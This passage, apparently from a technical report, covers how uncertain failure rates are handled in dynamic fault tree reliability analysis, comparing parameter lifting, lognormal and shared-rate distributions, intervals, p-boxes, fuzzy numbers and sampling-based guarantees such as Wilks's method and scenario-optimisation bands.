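- **Approximating the exponential.** The probability of leaving a state during a step contains e^(−rδ), which parameter lifting cannot handle. The program replaces it with the first few terms of its power series, choosing one version that is slightly too high and another that is slightly too low. This error is very small compared with the discretisation error.
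- **Parameter lifting.** As before, an unknown rate may take different values in different states.

Only the third error vanishes as the regions shrink. If the discretisation error alone keeps a region from being proved safe, splitting the region further won't help. The program tries to detect this and shortens the steps instead.

Shorter steps take more computation. For the monitor example with α = 2 and μ = t = 1, the highest exit rate is 3, and keeping the discretisation error below 0.001 takes about 4,500 steps. Uniformisation achieves a smaller error with ten ticks. The number of steps also grows with the square of the highest exit rate. In one test, raising the upper end of a rate's range from 2 to 20 increased the time for a single check from 0.12 to 12.4 seconds, and reducing the allowed error to a tenth multiplied the time by a further ten. Fast repairs would increase the number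 of steps far more. The earlier example with six-minute repairs and a deadline of 100,000 hours needs about a million ticks with uniformisation, but discretisation would need about 500 trillion steps for an error of 0.001.

Van de Glind and colleagues compared the two programs on ordinary Markov chains, with two unknown parameters and a limit of 15 minutes:

| Model | States | PRISM-PSY | New method after 15 minutes |
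|---|---|---|---|
| Kanban (a production line) | 4,600 | 99.9% decided in 67 seconds | 73.4% decided |
| Polling (a server visiting queues) | 6,912 | 99.9% decided in 20 seconds | 89.1% decided |
| Tandem (two queues in a row) | 861 | Not supported | More than 80% decided |

PRISM-PSY is clearly the better choice where it applies. The new method is for models it can't handle, above all those with open choices.

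Choices that the model leaves open can considerably change how much of the parameter region meets the limit. In a polling model, 90% of the region met the limit with the best choices, but only 20% met it whatever the choices. In a job scheduling model, the figures were 42% and zero. The second figure is normally the relevant one for a safety argument, unless the engineers control the choices.

The program also answered yes-or-no questions about whole regions, most of them within a second. But whenever the question was whether every set of rates met the limit, the answer was no, which a single counterexample can show. These times are therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to prove a large region safe. The mapping experiments are better evidence, and nearly all of them ran out of time with part of the region undecided.

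Van de Glind and colleagues give dynamic fault trees as one reason for studying Markov automata, but none of their nine test models is a fault tree. Alternatively, the analyst can replace the fixed deadline with a random one, which turns F(t) into an eventual failure probability that the older tools can already handle. However, the risk is then proven to stay below the limit only for the random deadline, and the analyst has to allow separately for the difference between the two deadlines.

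### Regions that span orders of magnitude

Most of the regions in these deadline experiments are narrow. In the mapping tests, no unknown rate varied by more than a factor of seven, and several varied by a factor of two or less. Only one parameter, a probability, had a wider range, from 0.01 to 0.99. Wider ranges give looser first bounds and require more splitting, and for deadlines the highest rate in the region determines how much computation each check takes.

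The percentage decided is also harder to interpret when the ranges are wide. Junges and colleagues measure the size of a box by multiplying the lengths of its sides on a linear scale. Suppose two rates each lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per hour. The corner where both are below 10⁻⁶ makes up a quarter of the region on a logarithmic scale but only 0.8% on a linear one, so a program could report 99% of the region decided without having decided any of that corner.

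For rates known only by order of magnitude, it makes more sense to split each range at its geometric midpoint and measure coverage on a logarithmic scale. This changes which boxes the program examines first and when it can reasonably stop. The bounds for any given box stay the same, because parameter lifting uses only the ends of each range.

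## How can ignorance of the rates be described?

Parameter synthesis needs only a lower and an upper bound for each rate, and it treats every value in between alike. An analyst often knows more, for example that a rate near 10⁻⁵ per hour is much more plausible than one near 10⁻⁴. Sometimes the analyst knows less, because nobody can give an upper bound. How we describe this knowledge can determine whether a system appears to meet its limit.

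The monitor example is enough to compare the descriptions. Suppose the best guess for both the monitor's rate μ and the component's rate α is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a mission lasts t = 10 hours. The unreliability is then close to αμt²/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that the limit on unreliability is 10⁻⁷, and that each rate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Lognormal rates and the error factor

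A rate has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This suits rates known by order of magnitude, because the rate can't be negative and a guess is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. Two numbers fix the distribution: the median and the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. With an error factor of 10, the rate lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median with 90% probability. The natural logarithm of the rate has standard deviation

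σ = ln(error factor)/1.645

because the 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. An error factor of 10 gives σ = 1.40.

The mean of a lognormal rate is e^(σ²/2) times its median, because the distribution's long upper tail raises the mean. The mean is 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3, 2.7 times for 10, 8.5 times for 30 and 50 times for 100. An analyst who enters an expert's "typical" value as the mean can therefore be far too optimistic.

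The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used lognormal rates in its Reactor Safety Study. The study's appendix *Failure Data* (1975) describes how analysts collected figures from military, space, industrial and nuclear records. The sources generally agreed to within one or two orders of magnitude. For each type of component, the analysts chose a range that covered about 90% of the figures, rounded its ends to 1 or 3 times a power of ten, and treated the ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles. They gave a running emergency diesel generator, for example, a range of 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻² failures per hour, so its median is 3 × 10⁻³ and its error factor is 10. A range one order of magnitude wide has an error factor of about 3.

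The NRC accepted such wide ranges because the study needed results only to the nearest order of magnitude. The agency also wanted the distributions to reflect differences among 100 reactors, so part of the spread came from real variation between plants, not from ignorance. Someone who uses one of these distributions for a single system is using it to express a belief about one fixed rate, which the appendix also allows.

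Multiplying two lognormal rates adds their logarithms. If the rates are independent, the variances of the logarithms also add, so the logarithm of αμt²/2 has standard deviation √2 × 1.40 = 1.98. The unreliability then has an error factor of e^(1.645 × 1.98), or about 26, and a mean about 7 times its median. The error factor is 26 rather than 100 because two independent rates are seldom both at their extremes.

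### When two components share one unknown rate

Suppose the monitor and the component contain the same type of circuit board, which causes nearly all their failures. Then there is only one unknown rate, λ, and the unreliability is close to λ²t²/2. A tenfold error in λ therefore always becomes a hundredfold error in the unreliability.

| Unreliability | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
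| Two independent rates | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One shared rate | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

With a shared rate instead of independent rates, the error factor rises from 26 to 100, and the mean rises from 7 to 50 times the median. If the limit of 10⁻⁷ applies to the mean, the system meets it with independent rates but exceeds it with a shared one, although each rate has the same distribution in both cases.

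Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this the state-of-knowledge correlation in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the NRC (a PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment). They use data from "Pitfalls in risk calculations" (Apostolakis and Kaplan, 1981) for a system of two valves that fails if neither valve opens. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two means gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, but if both valves have the same unknown probability, the true mean for the system is the mean of that probability's square, 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. The mean of the square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance of the valves' shared probability. Ignoring the correlation understates the mean of the system's failure probability by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a factor of about 50.

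Two parts that share a rate still fail independently once we know the rate, whereas in a common-cause failure one event disables both. Drouin and colleagues therefore want both effects in the model. They also warn about programs that save time by discarding unlikely combinations of failures, for example those below 10⁻⁹ per year. If a program estimates these frequencies as though the rates were independent, it may discard combinations that belong in the result.

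The size of this effect depends on how much of the risk comes from components with a common rate. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reports that the effect raised the calculated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several plant models. Similarly, the earlier Reactor Safety Study found that setting all rates within a class of components equal widened the error bands by less than a factor of ten, mainly because single failures, human error and maintenance dominated the risk.

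These findings don't apply to poorly known rates in highly redundant systems. According to EPRI, at an error factor of 3, the increase from pairs of components with a shared rate stays below 10% only if those pairs contribute less than about 18% of the risk. The threshold drops to about 2% at an error factor of 10 and to far below 1% at 30. In the monitor example, the pair contributes all of the risk.

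The remedy in the NRC guidance is to draw one random value for each shared rate in every round of a simulation and use it for all the components concerned. A parametric Markov chain does this automatically if those components have the same letter. The exact formula for the monitor example becomes

F(t) = ½ × (1 − e^(−λt))²

and substituting a sampled λ changes both components together. The formula also shows that the unreliability can never exceed one half in this case, because two identical parts are equally likely to fail first.

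Sharing a rate can also reduce the uncertainty. The eventual failure probability, μ/(α + μ), is exactly one half when α and μ are the same rate, whatever its value. If they are independent, each with an error factor of 10, the probability's 90% range runs from 4% to 96%. The difference arises because we square each elasticity and then add for independent rates, but add first and then square for a shared rate. With a shared rate, elasticities of +½ and −½ therefore cancel, while two elasticities of 1 reinforce each other. Ignoring a shared rate thus does not understate the uncertainty for every result of a dynamic tree.

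Components may also be related without being identical. We can then write their rates as α = λa and μ = λb, where λ is a shared factor and a and b are specific to each component. If half the variance of each log-rate comes from λ, the unreliability has an error factor of 54 and a mean 19 times its median. These products are still polynomials, so state elimination can handle them, but PRISM-PSY cannot because it allows only one parameter per rate.

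### Intervals without probabilities

The simplest alternative to a distribution is an interval. If both rates lie between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per hour, the unreliability lies between 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, whether or not the rates are equal. The analyst makes no claim about which values are likely or how the rates are related. But the result spans a factor of 10,000 and includes the limit of 10⁻⁷, so the analyst can't tell from it whether the system meets the limit.

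The interval Markov chains behind generalised parameter lifting treat the interval on each transition as a separate unknown, which can discard much information. If the monitor and the component have the same unknown rate, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the eventual failure probability is exactly 50%. The interval chain allows the two rates to differ, so it gives a range of 1% to 99%. Parameter lifting would still give 50%, because it allows the shared rate to differ between states but not within a state.

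As with parameter lifting, the interval chain loses no precision if raising the rate of any transition moves the result in the same direction. For example, a component with an identical cold spare has a mean time to failure of 2/λ. The interval chain gives the correct range for it because, in the worst case, both transitions have their highest rates at the same time.

### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, specifies more than an interval but less than a single distribution. It sets upper and lower bounds on the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability that the rate is at or below each value. The true curve may lie anywhere between these bounds, so an analyst can state a few percentiles without assuming a shape for the distribution.

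Suppose the shared rate λ has its 5th percentile at 10⁻⁶, its median at 10⁻⁵ and its 95th percentile at 10⁻⁴, and can't exceed 10⁻³ per hour. The mean unreliability is highest when all the probability in each band is at the top: 5% at 10⁻⁶, 45% at 10⁻⁵, 45% at 10⁻⁴ and 5% at 10⁻³. Averaging λ²t²/2 over these values gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Moving the probability to the bottom of each band gives the lowest mean, 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. The lognormal distribution with the same three percentiles gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, near the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale.

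Without the upper limit of 10⁻³, the top 5% of the distribution could consist of rates so high that the unreliability reaches its maximum of one half, and the mean unreliability could be as high as 2.5%. Three percentiles therefore barely constrain the highest possible mean unless we also know how high the rates can be.

P-boxes can also represent ignorance about how two rates are related. *Dependence in Probabilistic Modeling, Dempster-Shafer Theory, and Probability Bounds Analysis*, a Sandia National Laboratories report by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), summarises methods for this. Suppose α and μ each have the lognormal distribution from before, but we don't know whether they are independent, shared or otherwise linked. The 95th percentile of the unreliability could then be as high as 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice its value for a fully shared rate, so full sharing is not always the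 most cautious assumption. This worst case occurs if both rates fall in their top 5% together, but the most extreme values of one are paired with the milder values of the other. Every case in that group then gives an unreliability at least 240 times the median, whereas with a shared rate the mildest cases combine two mild values and give only 100 times the median.

The same report covers Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns weights to intervals instead of single values. Suppose one expert puts the shared rate λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, another puts it between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and we trust them equally. The system meets the limit of 10⁻⁷ if λ is at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. This holds for every rate in the first interval but only some in the second, so the probability of meeting the limit is between 50% and 100%. We don't have to assume a distribution within either interval.

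### Fuzzy numbers

A fuzzy number gives every possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how well the value fits a description such as "about 10⁻⁵". For example, membership might be 1 at 10⁻⁵ and fall linearly on a logarithmic scale to 0 at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The rates with a membership of at least one half then form an interval from 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Each membership level defines such an interval, so a fuzzy number is equivalent to a set of nested intervals. A plain interval is the special case in which they are all the same.

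If both rates in the monitor example have this description, each level gives a range for the unreliability:

| Membership level | Range of the unreliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Just above 0 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Memberships combine differently from probabilities. If two rates each have a membership of 0.5, their combination also has a membership of 0.5, because the rule takes the lower of the two, whereas two independent events with a probability of 0.5 each have only a 0.25 probability of happening together. Fuzzy numbers therefore do not reflect that several independent rates are unlikely to be extreme at once.

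Engineers have used fuzzy fault trees since the 1980s, often with approximations. The product of two triangular fuzzy numbers is not triangular, and approximating it as triangular generally overestimates the failure probability, with no guaranteed bound on the error. Many analysts convert the fuzzy numbers into single values before the calculation, so the result shows no uncertainty.

In 2025, Dang and colleagues formally defined fuzzy fault trees and gave an exact method for calculating the interval at each level. Because the unreliability of a static tree increases monotonically with its inputs, setting every input to its lower end gives the lower end of the result, and likewise for the upper end. An ordinary fault tree program therefore needs two runs per level. On 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes, the calculation generally took less than three seconds per tree.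 The test inputs varied by only 20% either way, but wider intervals would need the same number of runs.

Dang and colleagues leave dynamic trees to future work. The two-run method fails for the monitor example because the unreliability can peak between the endpoints of a range for α. But part of their proof still applies. For any continuous function, the result at each level is the function's full range over the box of input intervals. The unreliability of a dynamic tree is continuous in its failure rates if the tree leaves no choices open, so the fuzzy result is well defined. Finding it requires solving a region problem at each level instead of running a program twice. Region methods such as PRISM-PSY could give guaranteed outer bounds, which would be looser than the exact ranges available for static trees.

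### Does a single distribution claim too much?

Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, criticise risk assessments that reduce uncertainty to single probability estimates, because these hide both the possible range and the assumptions behind it. A distribution for each rate answers that criticism because it shows a range. The remaining dispute is whether the distribution contains more information than the analyst has.

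Suppose we know only that a rate lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The probabilities that a uniform distribution assigns depend on the scale. A distribution uniform in the rate gives a 91% chance that the rate exceeds 10⁻⁵, while one uniform in its logarithm gives 50%. The interval gives no reason to prefer either scale, so no distribution simply represents not knowing the rate.

Assuming that the rates are independent can also make the uncertainty look smaller without any data on the components to justify it. Suppose a system fails as soon as any one of its ten components fails, and each component's failure rate has an error factor of 10. If the rates are independent, the error factor of the total rate is only about 3, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the rates all come from one handbook and are all too high or too low by the same factor, the error factor of the total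 is still 10.

Evidence suggests that the exact shape of the distribution often matters little. In a study of safety systems at nuclear plants, Martz, Beckman and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis*, found that lognormal, log-uniform and two other skewed distributions gave quite similar results. Whether the distribution was symmetric or skewed mattered much more.

The distribution's shape can matter more when components share a very uncertain rate. In the monitor example with a lognormal shared rate, the mean unreliability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁷. About 88% of that mean comes from the highest 5% of rates, about which the analyst knows least. A log-uniform distribution with the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles has no such long tail, and its mean of 8 × 10⁻⁸ meets the limit. An analyst who knows only those three percentiles has no basis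 for choosing between the two distributions.

The main objection to using intervals alone is that they are often too wide to guide a decision. If a system fails only after four components have failed, and each rate spans a factor of 100, the unreliability over a short mission spans a factor of 100 million. If the rates are instead independent and lognormal, each with a 90% range spanning a factor of 100, the 90% range of the unreliability spans a factor of 10,000. That is still wide, but it may be narrow enough to choose between two designs. The ends of an interval are also judgments. If an expert can't say whether a rate of 10⁻³ is possible, setting the upper end at 10⁻⁴ hides that doubt too.

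Regulation also favours distributions. Drouin and colleagues note that most nuclear limits apply to mean values, and an interval has no mean. The industry standard behind their guidance accepts an interval, or even a discussion in words, only for the least demanding of its three categories of analysis. Of the other two, one requires distributions for the significant failures and the other requires them for all failures. Even so, the guidance says the mean does not use all the information in a distribution.

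The mean also becomes harder to interpret as the uncertainty grows. In typical nuclear assessments, it lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles. For a lognormal result with an error factor of 100, it lies at the 92nd percentile. Above an error factor of about 220, it exceeds the 95th, so a system can be more than 95% likely to meet its limit and still fail a test based on the mean.

Kutej and Rass use "ignorance" for cases where relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown and nobody can give even a plausible range. Neither distributions nor intervals help in these cases. For example, the fault tree could be missing a type of failure, which a wider distribution on the existing rates does not represent.

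For the rates in the tree, an analyst can check whether the choice of description changes the decision. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, it does. If the limit were 10⁻⁵, the monitor system would meet it with either distribution, with the intervals, and at the p-box's upper bound of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, provided that the shared rate can't exceed 10⁻³ per hour.

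## How many sampled rates are enough?

For the monitor example, we could work out the spread of the unreliability by hand because it was close to a product of two lognormal rates. Most trees offer no such shortcut, so analysts use sampling instead:

1. Draw a value for every unknown rate from its distribution.
2. Solve the chain with these values, as if they were the true rates.
3. Repeat with new values, and study how the results are spread.

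This works with any distribution that a computer can sample. It also works when the unreliability rises and then falls as a rate increases, because the extremes don't have to lie at the ends of the rate's range. But each draw requires solving the chain once, so it helps to know how few draws are enough.

### Sampling rates and simulating failures

In reliability work, "Monte Carlo simulation" often means simulating failures at fixed rates. Each run draws a random lifetime for each component and checks whether the system fails before the deadline. The share of runs that end in failure estimates the unreliability at those rates. When we sample rates instead, each draw gives its own unreliability, and these values differ because we don't know the true rates.

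The computation required also differs. With both rates at 10⁻⁵ per hour and a ten-hour mission, the monitor system has an unreliability of 5 × 10⁻⁹, so we would have to simulate about 200 million missions to see one failure. *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2016) reduces this number with importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and then corrects the estimate. According to the paper, an earlier proposal for dynamic trees used formulas that ignore the order of events and so suit only static trees.

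If a chain is too large to solve, we can simulate failures for each sampled set of rates, combining the two kinds of sampling. Chi and colleagues' method allows for this. From here on, we assume that the chain is solved numerically for each set.

### The largest of 59 results

The simplest guarantee comes from a method Wilks published in 1941. Suppose we want a figure at least as high as the 95th percentile of the unreliability. A single draw has a 95% chance of falling below that percentile. The chance that 59 independent draws all do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The largest of 59 results therefore exceeds the 95th percentile with slightly more than 95% confidence. With 58 draws, the confidence is just under 95%.

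The 95th percentile describes the spread of the unreliability over the possible rates, and the 95% confidence accounts for the chance that the draws are unrepresentative. The argument doesn't depend on the tree or the shape of the distributions, so 59 draws are enough however many rates are unknown. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the formula to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. The 99th percentile requires 299 draws for 95% confidence and 459 for 99% confidence.

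The largest result is only a crude estimate of the 95th percentile, though. In the monitor example with independent rates and error factors of 10, the 95th percentile is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The largest of 59 results will be above 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ half the time and above 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ one time in twenty. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes this tendency to overshoot as a major limitation of the method.

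Pál and Makai object in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that repeating the calculation can easily give a higher figure. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) repeated a 59-draw calculation 1,000 times, and in 234 cases the largest result exceeded the largest from the first attempt. Two analysts with the same model are equally likely, before either calculation starts, to get the higher figure. An analyst who ran the calculation several times and reported only the lowest maximum would lose the guarantee.

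We can reduce the overshoot by sampling more rates and using a lower-ranked result. The second largest of 93 results has the same guarantee as the largest of 59. In the monitor example, the second largest of 93 is typically 3.2 × 10⁻⁷.

Pál and Makai prefer a sign test, which counts how many results meet the limit. If all 100 sampled results meet it, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of the distribution does too. This directly tests whether the safety limit is met, but it does not estimate the unreliability.

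The formula changes if we want upper limits on two or more results at once. For two results, 93 draws are enough for 95% confidence that both limits hold for at least 95% of the distribution. This case is common because an unreliability curve has one result for every deadline we care about.

### Fitting a band around whole curves

In *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (2022), Badings, Jansen and colleagues developed a guarantee for whole curves. They start from an uncertain parametric chain, which is a parametric continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) with a probability distribution over its parameters. They need independent draws from this distribution but not a formula for it.

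Each sampled set of rates gives a curve F(t), which the program computes at a fixed set of deadlines. A band has a lower and an upper limit at each deadline. Its containment probability is the probability that a newly sampled set of rates gives a curve inside the band at all the deadlines. Because F(t) never decreases, its values at two neighbouring deadlines bound the curve between them.

To fit the band, the program minimises

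(sum of the band's widths) + ρ × (total distance by which curves miss the band)

where ρ is the "cost of relaxation". A high ρ makes it expensive to leave a curve outside, so the band is wide. Suppose there is one deadline, and six draws give unreliabilities of 2%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 9% and 20%. A band from 2% to 20% costs 18 and leaves nothing out. A band from 5% to 9% costs 4 for its width, plus 14ρ because the outermost results miss it by 3 and 11 points. The narrower band is therefore cheaper if ρ is below 1. Below ρ = ½, it becomes cheaper still to shrink the band to between 6% and 8%. The thresholds would be the same for any six values, because only the ranking of the results decides which ones the band leaves out.

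A band that fits the draws used to compute it may still miss new ones. How far we can trust it depends on how many of those draws determined it, a number Badings and colleagues call its complexity. This is the number of draws outside the band plus the smallest number of draws on its edges that would keep it in place. The band from 2% to 20% has a complexity of 2, because removing the other four draws would not move it. The band from 5% to 9% has a complexity of 4, because two draws lie outside it and two on its edges.

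For n draws, complexity c and confidence β, the containment probability is at least η, the smallest positive solution of

C(n, c) ηⁿ⁻ᶜ = (1 − β)/(2n) × S₁ + (1 − β)/(6n) × S₂

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things out of n. S₁ and S₂ are sums of C(i, c) ηⁱ⁻ᶜ, with i running from c to n − 1 in S₁ and from n + 1 to 4n in S₂. If c = n, the bound is zero. The guarantee means that if we repeated the whole procedure many times, the bound would be wrong in at most a fraction 1 − β of the repetitions.

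With 25 draws and a complexity of 4, Badings and colleagues report a bound of 0.615 at 90% confidence and 0.455 at 99.9%. The equation as printed gives about 0.58 at 90% confidence. Their figures match the equation if its first coefficient is doubled. At 100 draws and low complexity, the two versions differ by only about one percentage point.

Finding the exact complexity can require trying every combination of draws on the band's edges. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a toolbox for problems of this type, also treats the complexity as the hardest input to obtain. Badings and colleagues remove one edge draw at a time and put it back if the band moves. Their count may be too high, which makes the resulting bound lower than necessary but still valid.

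The method is a form of scenario optimisation, which solves a problem for a finite sample of cases and bounds the probability that the solution will fail for a new case. When each draw gives a single result, the method is close to Wilks's idea of ranking the results. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves a related link between scenario optimisation and conformal prediction, which ranks past errors to decide how wide a prediction interval should be.

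### How close the bound comes

One of the test cases was a fault tree for a railway crossing with 21 unknown rates, a chain of 8,401 states and 25 deadlines. Badings and colleagues fitted a band that contained all the sampled curves, then drew 1,000 new sets of rates and counted how many curves fell inside it. These are averages over ten repetitions:

| Draws used for the band | Bound at 90% confidence | Bound at 99.9% confidence | New curves inside, out of 1,000 |
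|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.895 | 0.835 | 954 |
| 200 | 0.945 | 0.912 | 980 |
| 400 | 0.975 | 0.958 | 990 |
| 800 | 0.986 | 0.977 | 995 |

With 100 draws, the bound is about six percentage points below the observed share, and with 800 it is within one point. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.9% lowers the bound by only six points at 100 draws and by less than one at 800.

Solving the chain for 100 draws took 75 seconds, and fitting the bands took six. At that speed, an analyst could also solve 1,000 extra draws in about twelve minutes and count how many fall inside the bands. If 954 did, the analyst could conclude from ordinary statistics, with 90% confidence, that the containment probability is above about 0.945, a higher lower bound than the 0.895 from the original 100. The bound by Badings and colleagues is most useful when the chain takes too long to solve for a second set of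 draws.

*Sampling-Based Verification for Markov Models* gives bands for the failure probability of a railway cabinet with and without inspections. A planner can use such bands to choose a maintenance schedule that still works if the failure rates differ from the best guess.

### Why 25 deadlines cost little more than one

Badings and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one that finds a separate guarantee for each deadline and then combines them. They used a fault tree called PCS, with six unknown rates and 25 deadlines:

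| Draws | Whole curve, 90% | Separate deadlines, 90% | Whole curve, 99.9% | Separate deadlines, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.908 | 0.045 | 0.848 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.937 | 0.212 | 0.903 | 0.103 |
| 400 | 0.976 | 0.461 | 0.960 | 0.322 |
| 800 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.975 | 0.567 |

The two methods differ only in their guarantees. They give the same band because the optimisation treats each deadline separately. For the simpler method's guarantee to hold at all 25 deadlines with 90% confidence, it must hold at each one with 99.6% confidence. With 100 draws, the bound is about 0.883 per deadline, and the product over all 25 is 0.883²⁵ ≈ 0.045.

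A band over 25 deadlines has 50 limits, but a bound of 0.908 corresponds to a complexity of only about 3, meaning that about three curves determine all 50 limits. A set of high failure rates tends to give the highest curve at nearly every deadline, so one draw can determine most of the upper edge and another most of the lower edge.

Priority gates can weaken this effect. In the monitor example, a worse component can make failure more likely by a short deadline but less likely by a longer one, so the curves for different rates can cross. The more the curves cross, the more of them make up the edges, and the lower the bound for the same number of draws.

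The simpler method is a weak competitor because it multiplies the 25 bounds as if the deadlines were unrelated, even though all the results come from the same draws. But joint guarantees have an advantage beyond this comparison too. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) proves much tighter joint guarantees in a more general setting, where each requirement can have its own data.

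### Solving large chains approximately

For large trees, solving the chain takes most of the time. Badings and colleagues therefore extended the method to work with approximate solutions. Their program builds only the states that the system is reasonably likely to reach. It then solves this partial chain twice, once counting every missing state as a failure and once counting none as failures. The true unreliability lies between the two results, and adding states narrows the gap.

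The program fits a band around these intervals instead of around exact values. Badings and colleagues prove that this band always contains the exact band, meaning the one fitted to the exact values. However, a fit to intervals can have a lower complexity than the exact fit, which would make the bound too optimistic. The program therefore counts every draw that might lie on or outside the exact band's edges.

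At first this can give a very poor bound. For a larger version of the railway crossing, with 29 unknown rates, rough solutions for 100 draws gave a containment bound of 2.1%. The program then refined only the draws at the edges of the band, since a draw well inside it affects neither the band nor the complexity. Refining 31 of the 100 draws raised the bound to 74.7%.

Approximation saved the most time on a fault tree for a computer system with 24 unknown rates. One exact solution took 15 minutes, so 100 would have taken about 25 hours. Approximate solutions for 100 draws took 194 seconds in total, and the gap between the lower and upper values was less than 1% for each draw. For a smaller version with five unknown rates, approximation was slower, taking 9.8 seconds for 100 solutions compared with 6.4 seconds for 100 exact ones.

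### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The containment probability is the probability that the band contains the curve for a new draw of rates from the analyst's chosen distribution. It is also the probability that the band contains the real system's curve only if that distribution fairly describes what we know about the real rates.

Suppose we give both rates in the monitor example an error factor of 3 around 10⁻⁵ per hour, but both are really 10⁻⁴. The true unreliability is then 5 × 10⁻⁷. The largest of 59 results will typically be about 4 × 10⁻⁸, less than a tenth of that. More draws won't fix this, because even the largest of a million would typically be just below the true value.

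The published experiments do not show how wide the bands become for poorly known rates. Badings and colleagues describe the distributions for only two of their models, and neither is a fault tree. One is an epidemic model whose two rates are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4% and 5% of the mean. The other is a model of a data buffer whose parameters are uniformly distributed over ranges that span at most a factor of three. The guarantee also holds for wider distributions, but a band that is almost certain to contain the next curve may then be too wide to be useful.

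Their program would also need some adaptation. Its page, *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates (SLURF)*, documents two kinds of distribution for a rate, a normal distribution and an interval with lower and upper limits. A normal distribution suits a rate known to within a few per cent, but one wide enough to cover a factor of ten either way also produces negative rates. The theory allows lognormal rates, but the page does not list them as an option.

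Badings and colleagues fit their bands on an ordinary scale. If the results span orders of magnitude, we could probably fit the band to their logarithms instead, though this is an inference that they did not test. Their theory requires the optimisation problem to be convex in the limits of the band but allows the results to depend on the rates in any way, so replacing each result with its logarithm should leave the guarantee intact. The fitted band should even be the same, because its limits depend only on the ranking of the results, which logarithms preserve. The benefit would be numerical, because a solver that stops once its error is below 10⁻⁸ is accurate enough for an unreliability of 0.3 but not for one of 5 × 10⁻⁹.

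The guarantee also does not cover the mean, which most nuclear limits apply to. A sample large enough to estimate a percentile can be much too small to estimate the mean. For example, when the monitor and the component share a lognormal rate with an error factor of 10, the highest 1% of rates contribute 68% of the mean unreliability. A set of 100 draws has a 37% chance of containing none of these rates, in which case its average will be far too low.

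### Sampling or a formula

The main advantage of sampling is that the number of draws needed does not depend on the number of unknown rates, because the bound uses only the number of draws, the complexity and the confidence. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe et al., 2022) reports the same result for checking whether a model meets a limit, and tests it on a drone with 900 random parameters. By contrast, the first synthesis method for dynamic fault trees handled at most three unknown rates because the formulas grow so quickly.

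With only a few unknown rates, a formula is still the better choice if we can compute it. We can evaluate it quickly at a million draws, which solves the problem with the mean, or change the distribution of the rates without solving any chains again.

Sampling can't replace parameter lifting when the limit must hold for every possible set of rates. If the 21 rates of the railway crossing are independent, the chance that all of them are in their highest 5% at once is about 5 × 10⁻²⁸, so no realistic sample will include such a case. Ignoring this case is reasonable only if the rates are independent. Otherwise, the analyst should also draw a shared factor, as in the last section.

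A compromise is to fit a simple polynomial to the sampled results, as Chi and colleagues do. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (Liu, Turrini and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version for discrete-time chains, which uses linear programming to find the low-degree polynomial with the smallest error margin. With a chosen confidence, the polynomial is within that margin for all but a small share of parameter values. Their program produced polynomials for more test problems than Storm or its rival PRISM could solve exactly. Chi and colleagues extended the method to models with open choices, and state that the guarantee covers the chosen sampling distribution, not every parameter value.

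For fault trees, this approach has two drawbacks. The number of coefficients grows with the number of unknown rates (a general quadratic polynomial in 21 rates has 253), so the fit needs more draws, whereas a band does not. The margin is also absolute, so an error of 0.001 hardly matters when the probability is 0.3 but is far larger than an unreliability of 10⁻⁷.

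## How well are the failure rates of AI components known?

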